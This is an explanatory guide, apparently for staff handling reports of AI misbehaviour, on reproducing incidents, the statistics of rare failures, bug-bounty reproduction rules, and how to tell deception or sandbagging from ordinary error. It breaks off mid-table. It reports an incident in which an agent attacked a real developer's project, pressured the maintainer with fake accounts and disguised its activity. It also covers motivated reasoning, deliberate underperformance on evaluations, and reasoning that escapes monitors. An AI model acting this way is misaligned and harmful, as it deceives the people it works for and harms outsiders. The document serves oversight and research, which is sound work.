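The model behind a name can change while the name stays the same. OpenAI's customers can request "chat-latest", which stands for the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, so someone who tested a November 20 report on November 25 would have been testing a different model. Models with ordinary names can change too. On September 25, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, without changing their names. If an agent had misread a screenshot and pressed the wrong button on September 24, a tester who tried the same task two days later might have found nothing wrong.

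To check whether the model changed, staff can compare the model name and date in the reporter's log with the developer's changelog. OpenAI lists both "gpt-5.5" and "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", and the second identifies much more precisely which version ran. Outsiders can't test a model once it has been retired.

A company can change its product's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, without changing the model itself. Suppose a coding tool's system prompt said "free up disk space without asking" until the company removed that line on Tuesday. The tool might delete backups on Monday but not on Wednesday, and a verifier would need a dated copy of the prompt to learn why. The company should have one, and the reporter's full log may include the text.

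The software around the model changes as well. Since October 30, OpenAI's hosted agents have by default condensed long conversations in the background. If a summary leaves out an instruction to spare the backups, the agent may delete them in a long session even though it spares them in a tester's short one. The log should show whether the software condensed the conversation before the deletion.

The model that answered may not be the one the reporter chose. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the Claude apps by default rerun a blocked Fable request on an Opus model if the category of request allows it, then stay on Opus for the rest of the conversation. A reporter could honestly blame Fable for something Opus wrote, and tests of Fable would not reproduce it. The apps show a notice and label the answer with the model's name, but a cropped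 screenshot may leave these out.

Customers who use the programming interface have to turn this switching on themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that after a switch, requests in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute model for about an hour. Those responses lack the block that marks a switch, so the staff should check the "model" field and the list of attempts in each response.

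A safety filter can block the tester's attempt even though it let the reporter's through. Anthropic's filters for Fable check files, memory, web results and connected services as well as the typed message, so they can block a prompt on one account and allow the same prompt on another. Anthropic also changes the filters, as it did with the biology filter on August 6, 2026.

One of these filters particularly hinders investigators. Someone who suspects deception may ask the model to write out its internal reasoning, but Anthropic blocks such requests without passing them to another model. The response contains a refusal code and usually a category, and Inspect, the testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, records both. Testers should count blocked runs separately because they don't show what the model would have done.

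**Account memory.** An assistant that has stored "this user likes old backups cleared out" might delete a backup that it would leave alone on a tester's new account. Investigators should look for the list of memories as it stood on the day of the event. The reporter should save a copy before changing anything.

The files and web pages an agent reads become part of its prompt, so the same request can get a different answer once they change. The agent in the backup report may have deleted the backup because the disk was 99% full, but the deletion would have freed space. A web page with a misleading instruction may be gone by the time anyone tests the report. If the transcript includes the results of the agent's tool calls, they show what it read. Disk snapshots and archived web pages can fill some gaps.

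Since October 2, OpenAI has let customers of its hosted agents retrieve the messages and tool calls from a single turn. A reporter can therefore send only the relevant turn, though the staff may still need the earlier instructions.

### What a tester can restore

If the reporter has a complete log, a tester might try to resume the conversation just before the deletion, but this is getting harder. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* explains that the model's stored reasoning works only with the exact conversation that produced it, and that changing earlier turns causes an error. A tester who blanks out a username to protect the reporter would probably have to remove the stored reasoning too, and would then be running a slightly different test.

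The developer may not keep its records for long. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* requires customers to accept 30-day data retention. The staff should plan on 30 days unless they know that the company keeps a particular record longer. A report that spends five weeks in a queue may arrive too late for a log check.

Xin and colleagues treat a model's answer as a function of the prompt, the seed, the model, the server setup and the state of the batch. For an agent, the files and websites it used also matter. The table shows who can restore each of these afterward.

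| What affected the run | Who can restore it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Typed messages and instruction files | An outside tester | The complete input from the reporter |
| Tools and folders | An outside tester, approximately | A list of the tools and a description or copy of the folders |
| Custom instructions and memories | An outside tester | A copy from the day of the event |
| Version, temperature and seed of an open-weight model | An outside tester | The settings from the log |
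| A closed model that has since changed or retired | Only the developer | An archived copy of the model |
| System prompt, routing rules and filters in the developer's own product | Only the developer | Dated copies of each |
| Seed used by a closed model | Only the developer | A record of the seed, if the server kept one |
| Other requests in the batch and stored calculations | Nobody, on an ordinary server | Repeated tests can show only what usually happens |
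| Random draws without a recorded seed | Nobody | Repeated tests, as above |
| Files, web pages and memories that nobody saved | Nobody | The original log is the only evidence of what they contained |

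## Reproducing the behavior and counting how often it occurs

If the staff rerun the backup session once and the backup survives, they have learned almost nothing. If the agent deletes a backup in 5% of such sessions, the backup will survive all five of five reruns 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). For a useful answer, the staff have to run the session many times, keep the conditions close to the user's, and decide beforehand how to count the results.

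In July 2026, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave several AI agents a cybersecurity challenge and access to the internet. One of the agents, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers re-created the accident without endangering anyone.

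### Deciding what counts

Before the first run, the staff should write down what counts as the behavior. In the backup case, a run could count as a deletion if the prompt included the instruction to leave the backups alone and the backup is missing at the end. It could count as a false assurance if the agent says in its last message that the backup is intact when it isn't. The user reported both behaviors, so the staff should count them separately. They also have to decide how to count borderline cases, such as an agent that moves the backup to the trash or runs a delete command that fails.

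The definition of a behavior can greatly change how often it is counted. Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the models' conduct into five categories and merged these into a yes or no. They counted a run as a "yes" even if the model only prepared an attack, and 42% of the runs across ten models met that definition. The figure would probably have been lower if they had counted only completed attacks.

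The plan should also set the number of runs in advance, because a tester who stops as soon as the behavior appears will overestimate its rate on average. If the true rate is 5%, the tester reports 100% when the first deletion occurs on the first run and 2.5% when it occurs on the fortieth. Over many such tests, the reported rates average about 16%, about three times the true rate.

To prove later that the plan came first, the staff can send its hash to someone outside the channel before they start.

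### Rebuilding the session

The next step is to run the exact input on the version named in the log, using the same settings. This means copying the user's messages and any file of standing instructions character for character, including typing errors. The answers will still vary, since even the load on the server can change them, as Thinking Machines Lab showed. If the developer has since released a new version, the staff can test that one too, but they need to count its results separately.

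Until the backup user sends the start of the log, the staff don't have the exact input. They could write a plausible opening themselves, but they would then be testing their own wording and should label the result a reconstruction.

Even the UK AISI researchers, who had the complete transcript, did not rerun it unchanged. They restarted the model from an automatic summary of its work, made just before the attack. The summary misleadingly described real people and parts of the internet with words such as "persona" and "sim", so the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones. This removed one innocent explanation for the attack, but it also means their runs don't measure how often the model would attack after reading the original summary.

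Repeating a harmful action can do harm again, so the agent should run in isolation, on a disposable virtual machine with a dummy backup, no real passwords and no internet connection. In the UK AISI reruns, the researchers had another model, with no internet access, write realistic responses to the models' commands instead of executing them.

However, a model may recognize that it is in a simulation. In a related test, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident because they couldn't trust the results. A few months earlier, Souly and colleagues had built a test setup that none of the models they tried could reliably distinguish from real use (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). A setup that fooled one model may not fool its successor.

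For the backup report, the staff can use a real disk full of worthless files instead of a simulated one. A real disk is cheap and responds consistently to the agent's commands. It should be as full as the user's disk was and contain ordinary clutter, without a folder name like "test_backup" that could reveal the test. Each run also needs a fresh copy of the disk, because once an agent deletes the backup, the next agent has none to delete.

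### Adding a control

If the agent does delete the backup and the staff suspect that a full disk is the cause, they could run 60 sessions with a full disk and 60 with a half-empty one, keeping everything else the same. They should shuffle the order of the runs so that if the developer updates the model halfway through, the update affects both groups.

Suppose the agent deletes the backup in 6 of the 60 full-disk sessions and in none of the others. If the disk made no difference, the six deletions were equally likely to fall anywhere among the 120 runs. The chance that all six fall in the full-disk group is

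C(60, 6) / C(120, 6) ≈ 0.0137

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives about 0.027. This is the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test. It means that if the disk had no effect, a split this uneven would turn up in about 1 experiment in 36. It does not mean that the disk is 97% likely to be the cause.

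The result is also fragile. With five deletions instead of six, the p-value would be 0.057, above the conventional limit of 0.05. If the staff tested five suspected causes this way, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 23%.

Sixty runs per group are too few for a behavior as rare as the one the user reported. If the agent deletes the backup in 5% of full-disk sessions and never otherwise, the staff have only an 8% chance of seeing six or more deletions in 60 runs. They would need about 160 runs in each group to raise that chance to 80%.

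A large effect takes far fewer runs to detect. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 statements to the summary indicating that the software maintainer was a real person with no connection to the challenge, or that the model was on the real internet. With all 16 statements included, Mythos 5 continued its attack in every one of 25 runs. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. The prohibition clearly reduced how often the model continued, but 3 in 25 is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%, so the experiment gives only a rough estimate of how often a prohibition fails.

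### Scoring, repeating and reporting

A short script can check whether the backup still exists at the end of a run. A reader has to judge whether the agent assured the user that the backup was safe, and that reader should not know which group the run came from. The staff can give the reader the final messages in random order, with the labels removed. They may also have to blank out remarks that would reveal the group, such as "your disk was nearly full". If a second person scores the same messages, the disagreements will show where the definition is vague.

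Large tests usually rely on automated graders. Järviniemi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 classify every run, although it was also one of the models they were testing. When the behavior is rare, most of the runs flagged by even a good grader can be false positives. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 3 of 300 runs, and the grader catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 2% of clean runs. It will flag about nine runs, six of them clean, so the agent will appear to misbehave in 2.9% of runs instead of 1%.

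In principle, the staff can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the corrected rate is (0.029 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02), or about 1%. But the correction works only with a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. Using 2.5% instead of 2% would lower the result to about 0.4%. It is safer for a person to read every flagged run, along with a random sample of the others to look for cases the grader missed.

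A second team should then repeat the test from the written instructions, with its own setup. If the first team accidentally left a file on the disk with instructions to free up space, the second team's agents would not have it. In the UK AISI case, Anthropic published an analysis, and UK AISI gave the transcripts to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, for another review. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the two groups discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

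Finally, the staff should report every run, including those that crashed, ran out of time or triggered a safety filter. In one UK AISI test, Claude Opus 4.8 reached its context limit in 153 of 200 runs before using up its turns. The researchers reported this and warned that the model's rate of misbehavior, which was low, might have been higher if the runs had been longer.

It is also important to count runs rather than actions, because an agent can take several actions in one run. UK AISI ran the original challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Dividing 19 by 122 would nearly double the apparent rate. Combining different models can also mislead. The overall rate was 8%, but according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 79 for the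 other models combined.

### How many runs it takes

If a behavior occurs in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number.

| True rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that 5 runs are all clean | Chance that 100 runs are all clean |
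|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 33% | Almost none |
| 5% | 59 | 77% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99.5% | 90% |

The backup user reported 2 deletions in about 40 sessions, or 5%. At that rate, the staff would need 59 runs, but a rate based on two cases is very uncertain. The exact 95% range is about 0.6% to 17%. At the lower limit, 40 sessions would produce two or more deletions only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit they would produce two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The staff might therefore need as few as 17 runs or as many as 490.

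If the agent had access to a backup in only 10 of the 40 sessions, the range for those sessions is about 2.5% to 56%. The staff would then need at most 118 runs, provided they gave the agent access to a backup in every run.

The user's own count probably overstates the rate, even if it is honest, because people who see nothing unusual don't write to a reporting channel. If 100 people each use the agent for 40 sessions and the true deletion rate is 1%, about six of them will see two or more deletions. If those six complain, each can truthfully report a rate of at least 5%.

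If no run shows the behavior, the staff can still set an upper limit on its rate. After 100 such runs, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of runs. A 3% limit would cast doubt on the user's figure of 5%, at least under the test conditions, but not on a rate of 1%.

Doctors have long faced the same problem with side effects that don't appear in a trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand that warned against treating zero observed events as zero risk. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) examines a rule that stops testing after enough clean runs to put the rate below a chosen limit. For a limit of 1%, that takes 299 runs.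 A behavior with a true rate of 0.5% would still produce 299 clean runs about 22% of the time. The tester could then correctly say that the rate is below 1%, but not that the behavior never happens.

A behavior can fail to appear in many trials even when that result is unlikely. In an experiment from *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a program that chose its steps at random should have completed one kind of task about once in 70 attempts, but it completed none in 256. The chance of that was only 2.5%.

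Some common statistical methods hide this uncertainty. The bootstrap estimates it by drawing repeatedly from the results already collected, but if all 100 runs were clean, every draw is clean too. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that the calculated range can then shrink to zero. The staff should use the exact binomial method instead.

### How an accurate count can still mislead

Testers who can't reproduce a behavior with the original prompt often change the wording until it appears. This can show that the behavior is possible, but not that it is common. Suppose a tester tries 200 wordings once each, and each has a 1% chance of leading to a deletion. The tester has an 87% chance of seeing at least one deletion. Any wording that led to a deletion did so on its only attempt, but its true rate is still 1%. To measure that rate, the tester has to run the same wording many more times and leave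 the first success out of the count.

Repeated runs may also have too much in common. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios based on the incident and ran Mythos 5 five times in each. It tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the 500 runs. But if a scenario tempts the model once, it will probably tempt it again, so 500 runs in 100 scenarios are less informative than one run in each of 500 scenarios. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent runs as

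n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With m = 5 and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 500 runs are worth about 167.

If the staff ran the test 300 times on copies of one disk, they would get a precise rate for that disk but learn little about other users' disks. To estimate how common the problem is among users, they should vary the folders, file names and tasks. If they only want to check whether this user's story is plausible, one faithful copy is more useful.

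A rate also depends on the conditions of the test. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs of the original challenge, compared with the 60% in the new scenarios. The two figures are compatible because they count different acts, and because the new scenarios always began after earlier attempts to solve the challenge had failed. Neither figure measures how often Mythos 5 attacks people in general, since few users put it in either situation.

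Even the wording of a follow-up question can change how common a behavior appears. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether continuing the attack would harm a real person. Six of seven often said that it would, then attacked anyway when they resumed the task. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did. A tester who tried several questions and published only the results of the one about harm would have made the problem look more widespread.

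### What the DEF CON hackers had to show

People who judge reports also have to decide how much reproduction to require. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest whose judges changed their minds about this partway through. In August 2024, 495 people at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

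A flaw was unexpected behavior outside the model's stated purpose and limits. The judges asked whether each report was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the behavior violated the model's documentation. They set no minimum failure rate, but they distinguished single failures from systematic ones. They most often rejected reports for giving only one example of a well-known kind of failure. Any model will fail sometimes, so one bad answer doesn't prove that it fails more often than its developer admits.

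Many participants were frustrated because they were used to ordinary software, where one working attack is enough. On the first day, the judges introduced a $50 award for an interesting single prompt and kept $500 for systematic failures. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and collected $50 for each. By the end of the day, the judges had stopped paying for single jailbreaks. One security engineer who had relied on them learned to demonstrate systematic failures instead and finished with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

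A reporting channel can make the same distinction without paying anyone, by recording a single example as a lead and telling the reporter what more is needed to make it a finding.

The contest had an advantage over an anonymous channel because its software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not present only the failures. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their own data. The staff handling the backup report have no such log of the user's 40 sessions, so they have to measure how often the behavior occurs in their own runs.

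The judges also had trouble with scoring. The software did not let participants label answers as safe or unsafe by hand, and the automatic scoring tools were "more confusing than useful". McGregor and colleagues consider hand labeling the most valuable feature they could have added.

While processing the reports, the judges found a mistake in their setup. They had expected WildGuard, a separate filter that came with the model OLMo, to block harmful requests. Instead, it only prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, and OLMo sometimes failed to. Many of the reports therefore described a fault in how the model and the filter worked together. Someone who tried to reproduce them on OLMo alone, or with a stricter filter, could have got different results.

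The judges included the developer's staff, who could change the documentation that defined what counted as a flaw. When a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, they revised the documentation to say the model was not for legal advice. That warned users but did not make the model less likely to do so. An outside channel should judge a report by what the model did and whom it could hurt, not only by the developer's description of the product.

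### What bug bounties require

Companies that pay for reports need to decide what "reproducible" means. OpenAI (2026), in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, requires an attack to work at least 50% of the time if it uses text, such as an instruction hidden on a web page, to hijack a user's agent and make it do something harmful or leak data. For other potentially harmful actions by an agent, the company asks for "plausible and material harm" and gives no figure.

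Other accounts make the 50% rule sound broader. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* lists several kinds of risk and gives the figure as a general condition. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes it as a requirement for safety reports in general. Under OpenAI's text, the rule would not apply to the missing backup, because no attacker was involved.

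According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward of $7,500 in OpenAI's bug bounty program is for "consistently reproducible" problems of high severity. The program's rules on the Bugcrowd platform, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum essay, make an exception for attacks that work only some of the time if their effect is serious enough, but the researcher has to show that the result was not "a one-off fluke".

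Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for flaws in its Copilot assistant at an event in February and March 2026. It set no minimum for how often a flaw had to occur, but the flaw had to be reproducible on the latest, fully patched version. Another Microsoft bounty program, which also covers flaws of moderate severity, has the same condition. The condition makes sense for a company paying for faults it can still fix, but it would be a bad rule for a channel meant to establish whether something happened, since an update can make the behavior in a true report impossible to reproduce.

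Some bounties measure how many different questions an attack works on instead of how often it works. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered its top prize of $25,000 for a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten dangerous biology and chemistry questions from a new chat. *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (July 2026) announced an ongoing private program that pays $50,000 for a similar universal jailbreak.

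| Program | What the person has to show | Minimum rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty: hijacked agents | An attacker's text causes a harmful action or a leak | 50% |
| OpenAI safety bounty: other harmful agent actions | Plausible and material harm | No figure |
| OpenAI biology bounty, 2025 | One prompt works on all ten questions | No figure for repeat runs |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty, 2026 | The flaw works on the latest version | No figure |
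| DEF CON contest, 2024 | The model systematically violates its documentation | No figure |

A percentage is also incomplete without a number of runs, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't give. An attack that works exactly half the time has about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than 5 times in 10 runs, so it would often fail a ten-run test. To be safe, a researcher would need either more runs or an attack that works much more often than the rule requires.

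### Rare but catastrophic actions

Asking for a high reproduction rate gives engineers something to test a fix against and discourages people from sending in every odd answer they come across, as the flood of $50 jailbreaks shows. But it suits frequent, fairly harmless faults better than rare, disastrous ones.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay calls 50% "far too high of a burden" and argues that one success may be all a terrorist group needs. An attacker can also keep trying, and an attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The objection is weaker when each failed attempt alerts the victim or gets the attacker banned, but many automated attacks carry little risk of either.

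Even without an attacker, a rare failure can occur because people run the model so many times. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) observes that very unlikely outputs can become certain to occur eventually when enough people use a model. Suppose an agent wipes a company's main database once in 100,000 sessions. That rate is 50,000 times lower than OpenAI's threshold for hijacked agents, but at a million sessions a day it would result in about ten wipes daily.

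Nobody could check such a report by rerunning the session, because ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 runs in which the behavior never occurs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* compares mathematical methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where repeated runs are impractical. These methods estimate the chance that a model will produce a particular output, which is a simpler problem than predicting what an agent will do over hours of work.

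A tester can sometimes reduce the number of runs needed by dividing the behavior into stages and starting at a later one. Suppose an agent finds the disk full in 1 session in 100, and deletes a backup in 1 in 20 of those sessions. The overall rate is 1 in 2,000, so a tester who started from the beginning would need about 6,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a deletion, compared with 59 if the disk were already full. The UK AISI researchers saved effort in a similar way by restarting the model just before the attack. The tester still has to find out how often disks fill up in ordinary use, and may need the developer's data for that.

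For grave reports, a threshold for expected harm is better than one for the reproduction rate. Expected harm is the reproduction rate multiplied by the number of sessions in which the behavior could occur and by the damage per occurrence. The channel should still ask for proof that the event was real, such as an authenticated log, but it should not require anyone to reproduce the event on demand.

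The same calculation can show that a less dramatic fault is worth pursuing. If the backup agent's true deletion rate were 0.6%, the lowest rate consistent with the user's count, the staff would have about a 55% chance of seeing no deletions in 100 runs. But at that rate, if people gave the agent access to their backups in 100,000 sessions a day, it would delete backups in about 600 of those sessions.

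## Telling deception and sandbagging from ordinary failure

Suppose the staff run the backup session 100 times. The agent deletes the backup in 6 runs, and in 4 of those it tells the user that the backup is intact. The user's account of events now looks sound, but the user also called it deception, and the runs don't establish that. An agent that looked in the wrong folder would make the same false statement as one that was hiding the deletion.

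A model doesn't have to be conscious to deceive someone, but its false statement must depend on what the model gains from making it. The staff can test for this after ruling out simpler explanations.

### Simpler explanations for a false statement

| Explanation | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The agent checked the wrong folder, or none | Read what its commands returned between the deletion and the assurance |
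| Role-play | An earlier message cast the agent as a character who never admits a fault | Remove the story but keep the task, the files and the question |
| Hidden instruction | A system prompt, memory or project file told the agent to reassure users | Get the complete input, remove the instruction and rerun |
| Wrong tool result | The backup program printed "verified" after a failed check | Run the same command by hand and compare its message with the disk |

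Testers can easily miss an instruction hidden in a system prompt. For example, a customer might report that a coding tool falsely assured them their data was safe, when the company that sells the tool had written "always reassure customers that their data is safe" in its system prompt. If the false assurance disappears when a tester removes that line, the customer's complaint is valid, but the company's instruction is at fault rather than the model.

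To rule out a factual error, the staff need to see what the agent did between running the delete command and saying the backup was intact. If it listed the right folder, saw no backup and still said the backup was intact, its statement contradicts its own record. If it listed another folder with a similarly named file, it probably made a mistake. If it listed no folder, it made the claim without checking, which may just be carelessness.

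Even the delete command may not show that the agent had information that the backup was gone. A command to remove every file older than 30 days could delete the backup without naming it. The software may also have summarized the conversation and left out the deletion. The staff therefore need the text the model received as input when it gave the assurance, which may be shorter than the full log.

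They can then give that text to 20 fresh copies of the model and ask each whether the backup still exists. If 19 answer that it is gone, the model can read the record correctly, so a misreading is an unlikely explanation. If only 10 do, a misreading remains quite plausible.

### Does the agent gain anything by it?

The next test varies what the agent has to lose by telling the truth. The tester prepares three versions of the session. Each resumes just after the backup has disappeared, when the user asks whether the backup is intact. The last two columns show made-up results that would support opposite conclusions.

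| Version | Something to hide? | False assurances if deceptive | False assurances if mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the backup against instructions | Yes | 24 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| The agent deleted it with permission | No | 2 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Another program deleted it, and the agent had instructions to leave it alone | No | 3 of 60 | 25 of 60 |

The third version keeps the instruction to leave the backups alone but removes the reason to conceal anything. It is needed because the instruction itself might mislead the agent into inferring that the backups still exist. The record must show the missing file equally clearly in all three versions.

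If the agent almost never makes the false statement when it has nothing to hide, the statement fits the definition of deception. The cause could still be fairly simple, such as training that rewarded reports of success so consistently that the model learned to avoid admitting failure. The result would not establish scheming, which requires a covert goal.

### The incident of July 2026

UK AISI faced a similar question about a real event. Its *Incident Report* describes the exercise in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to vouch for it. The staff had switched off the developers' misuse filters and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. On July 28, 2026, a security alert about data leaving a test machine led them to the activity, and they stopped all the runs within an hour.

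Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions found in 10 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. When someone publicly questioned the malicious code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but social engineering wasn't explicitly forbidden. The task was hard, and in some runs a setup mistake made it look as if no permitted solution existed. UK AISI thinks this may have made the models more likely to break the rules. It can't be the whole explanation, because an agent also broke the rules in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

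An agent that invents people to win someone's trust is acting deceptively, whether or not it believes that person is real. In August, UK AISI could not determine whether the agent had recognized that its target was real. Cybersecurity exercises often contain simulated people, so the agent could have made an honest mistake. Its written reasoning supported both interpretations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage concluding that "GitHub is genuinely real", but the agent then treated the developers as part of the exercise.

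### What the replay showed about motive

The replay by Järviniemi and colleagues, published on October 23, tested whether better information would have stopped the agent. The researchers gave the models summaries with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to all 16 of the clarifications that the target was a real outsider. They ran each model 25 times at each of these nine levels, choosing the clarifications at random, so the results show the effect of more information but not the effect of any single clarification.

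The researchers also asked the models direct questions at the same point. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and hurt a real person. But when it resumed the task instead of answering questions, it kept attacking just as often, even with all 16 clarifications.

An honest mistake is a poor explanation for the replayed attacks, because the summary contained the necessary information and the model could interpret it correctly when asked. This evidence is weaker for the original run, in which the agent had fewer clues and a summary that described real people as "personas".

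The researchers suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached its conclusions partly because they would let it finish the task. They compiled 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the target was simulated. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding tool, though many human developers' projects do too. Another was that the clock showed 2026. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable models from the same developer.

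All the clearly bad arguments favored the conclusion that allowed the attack, which was that the target was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the target was a real person, and arguments for a false conclusion are more likely to be bad than arguments for a true one. A fairer test would add a matching case in which the target was simulated and check whether the errors still favored whatever conclusion helped the task.

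In a further, more persuasive experiment, the researchers took 25 runs with all 16 clarifications and questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the target was simulated, even though the new evidence in most runs pointed the other way. Another model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed what the agent had observed during the attack. It judged that the new evidence pointed away from any connection between the target and the exercise in 18 runs, pointed neither way in 6, and supported a connection in only 1.

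The replay did not establish what caused this bias. Järviniemi and colleagues think the most likely motive was completing the assigned task, but call this difficult to analyze. They suspect that training favored models whose reasoning reached convenient conclusions, but had no access to the training data that could confirm this. Another possibility is that safety training worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. The replays also began with the attack already under way, so they provide more evidence about why it continued than about why it started.

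Anthropic found "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" in similar incidents from its own tests. The findings of both investigations can be explained without a hidden, long-term goal. A model that will harm a stranger to complete an exercise is dangerous even without such a goal. Someone who reported the incident as "scheming" would have been right that the model was dangerous, but would have claimed more about its motive than the evidence supported.

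### What visible reasoning is worth

A reasoning model's written working, called its chain of thought, is often the most tempting evidence in a report. Järviniemi and colleagues had the full chain of thought for every model and say they could not have understood the incident without it. But they warn that it comes from the model under investigation and that they had no clear way to verify it.

A written plan to mislead is strong evidence of deception if nothing in the prompt asked for one. If the backup agent wrote, "The backup is gone, but I'll say it's fine so the user accepts the work", few innocent explanations would remain. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of ordinary failure. In the replayed attacks, models mentioned harming real people in 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model.

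*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that measured a similar gap. Researchers added hints about the right answer to multiple-choice questions, and the models often switched to the hinted answer. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning only 20–30% of the time.

Suppose a deceptive agent reveals its plan in 25% of runs and a mistaken one never writes such a plan. If the staff start with a 50% estimate that the false assurance was deceptive, finding no plan should lower it only to about 43% (0.75 ÷ 1.75). The 25% figure comes from a different kind of task and is only illustrative, but the staff shouldn't close a case just because the reasoning looks innocent.

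A model's reasoning can also make a harmful act look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model had justified its actions with bad arguments. Investigators should therefore compare each claim in the reasoning with the tool results before it, instead of searching only for a confession.

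Most outside reporters see at best a summary of the agent's reasoning, which a second model may have written. When UK AISI's researchers used summaries, 15–45% of transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue. They think the summarizing model was refusing to summarize. A reporter who saw "I can't help with this" followed by an attack might reasonably conclude that the agent had lied about stopping. The staff need to find out whether the text is the original reasoning or a summary.

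### What a sandbagging report has to show

Suppose someone reports that a model scored 56% on a chemistry evaluation although it "obviously knows" the answers. To support a claim of sandbagging, the staff have to establish three things:

1. The model can answer these questions, or equally hard ones, in another setting.
2. Its score falls because of something about the evaluation.
3. No duller cause explains the fall.

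For the first two, the tester can ask the same 100 questions twice, once as ordinary homework help and once as a test on which a high score will lead to restrictions, keeping the model version, tools, settings and answer format the same. Summerfield and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of its answers right. The model did worse than it had without the warning, and it mentioned the need to underperform in its reasoning.

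That experiment also gave the model a goal of advancing mathematics, which supplied a motive. In another experiment, the prompt ordered the model to answer dangerous questions wrongly. Such tests show that a model can underperform on purpose, but not that it will do so without a prompt that encourages it.

Because the questions are the same in both settings, the tester can use McNemar's test, which ignores every question with the same result both times. Suppose the model answers 14 questions correctly only as homework and 4 correctly only in the evaluation, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the setting made no difference, each of those 18 questions would be equally likely to fall on either side. The two-sided p-value is

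p = 2 × [C(18, 0) + C(18, 1) + C(18, 2) + C(18, 3) + C(18, 4)] / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.03

If the counts were 20 and 10 questions instead of 14 and 4, the gap would still be 10 points, but the p-value would be about 0.10. The tester therefore needs the result for every question, not just the two total scores.

A significant gap still doesn't prove purpose, because several ordinary faults can depend on the setting too.

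| Duller cause | What the staff would see | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
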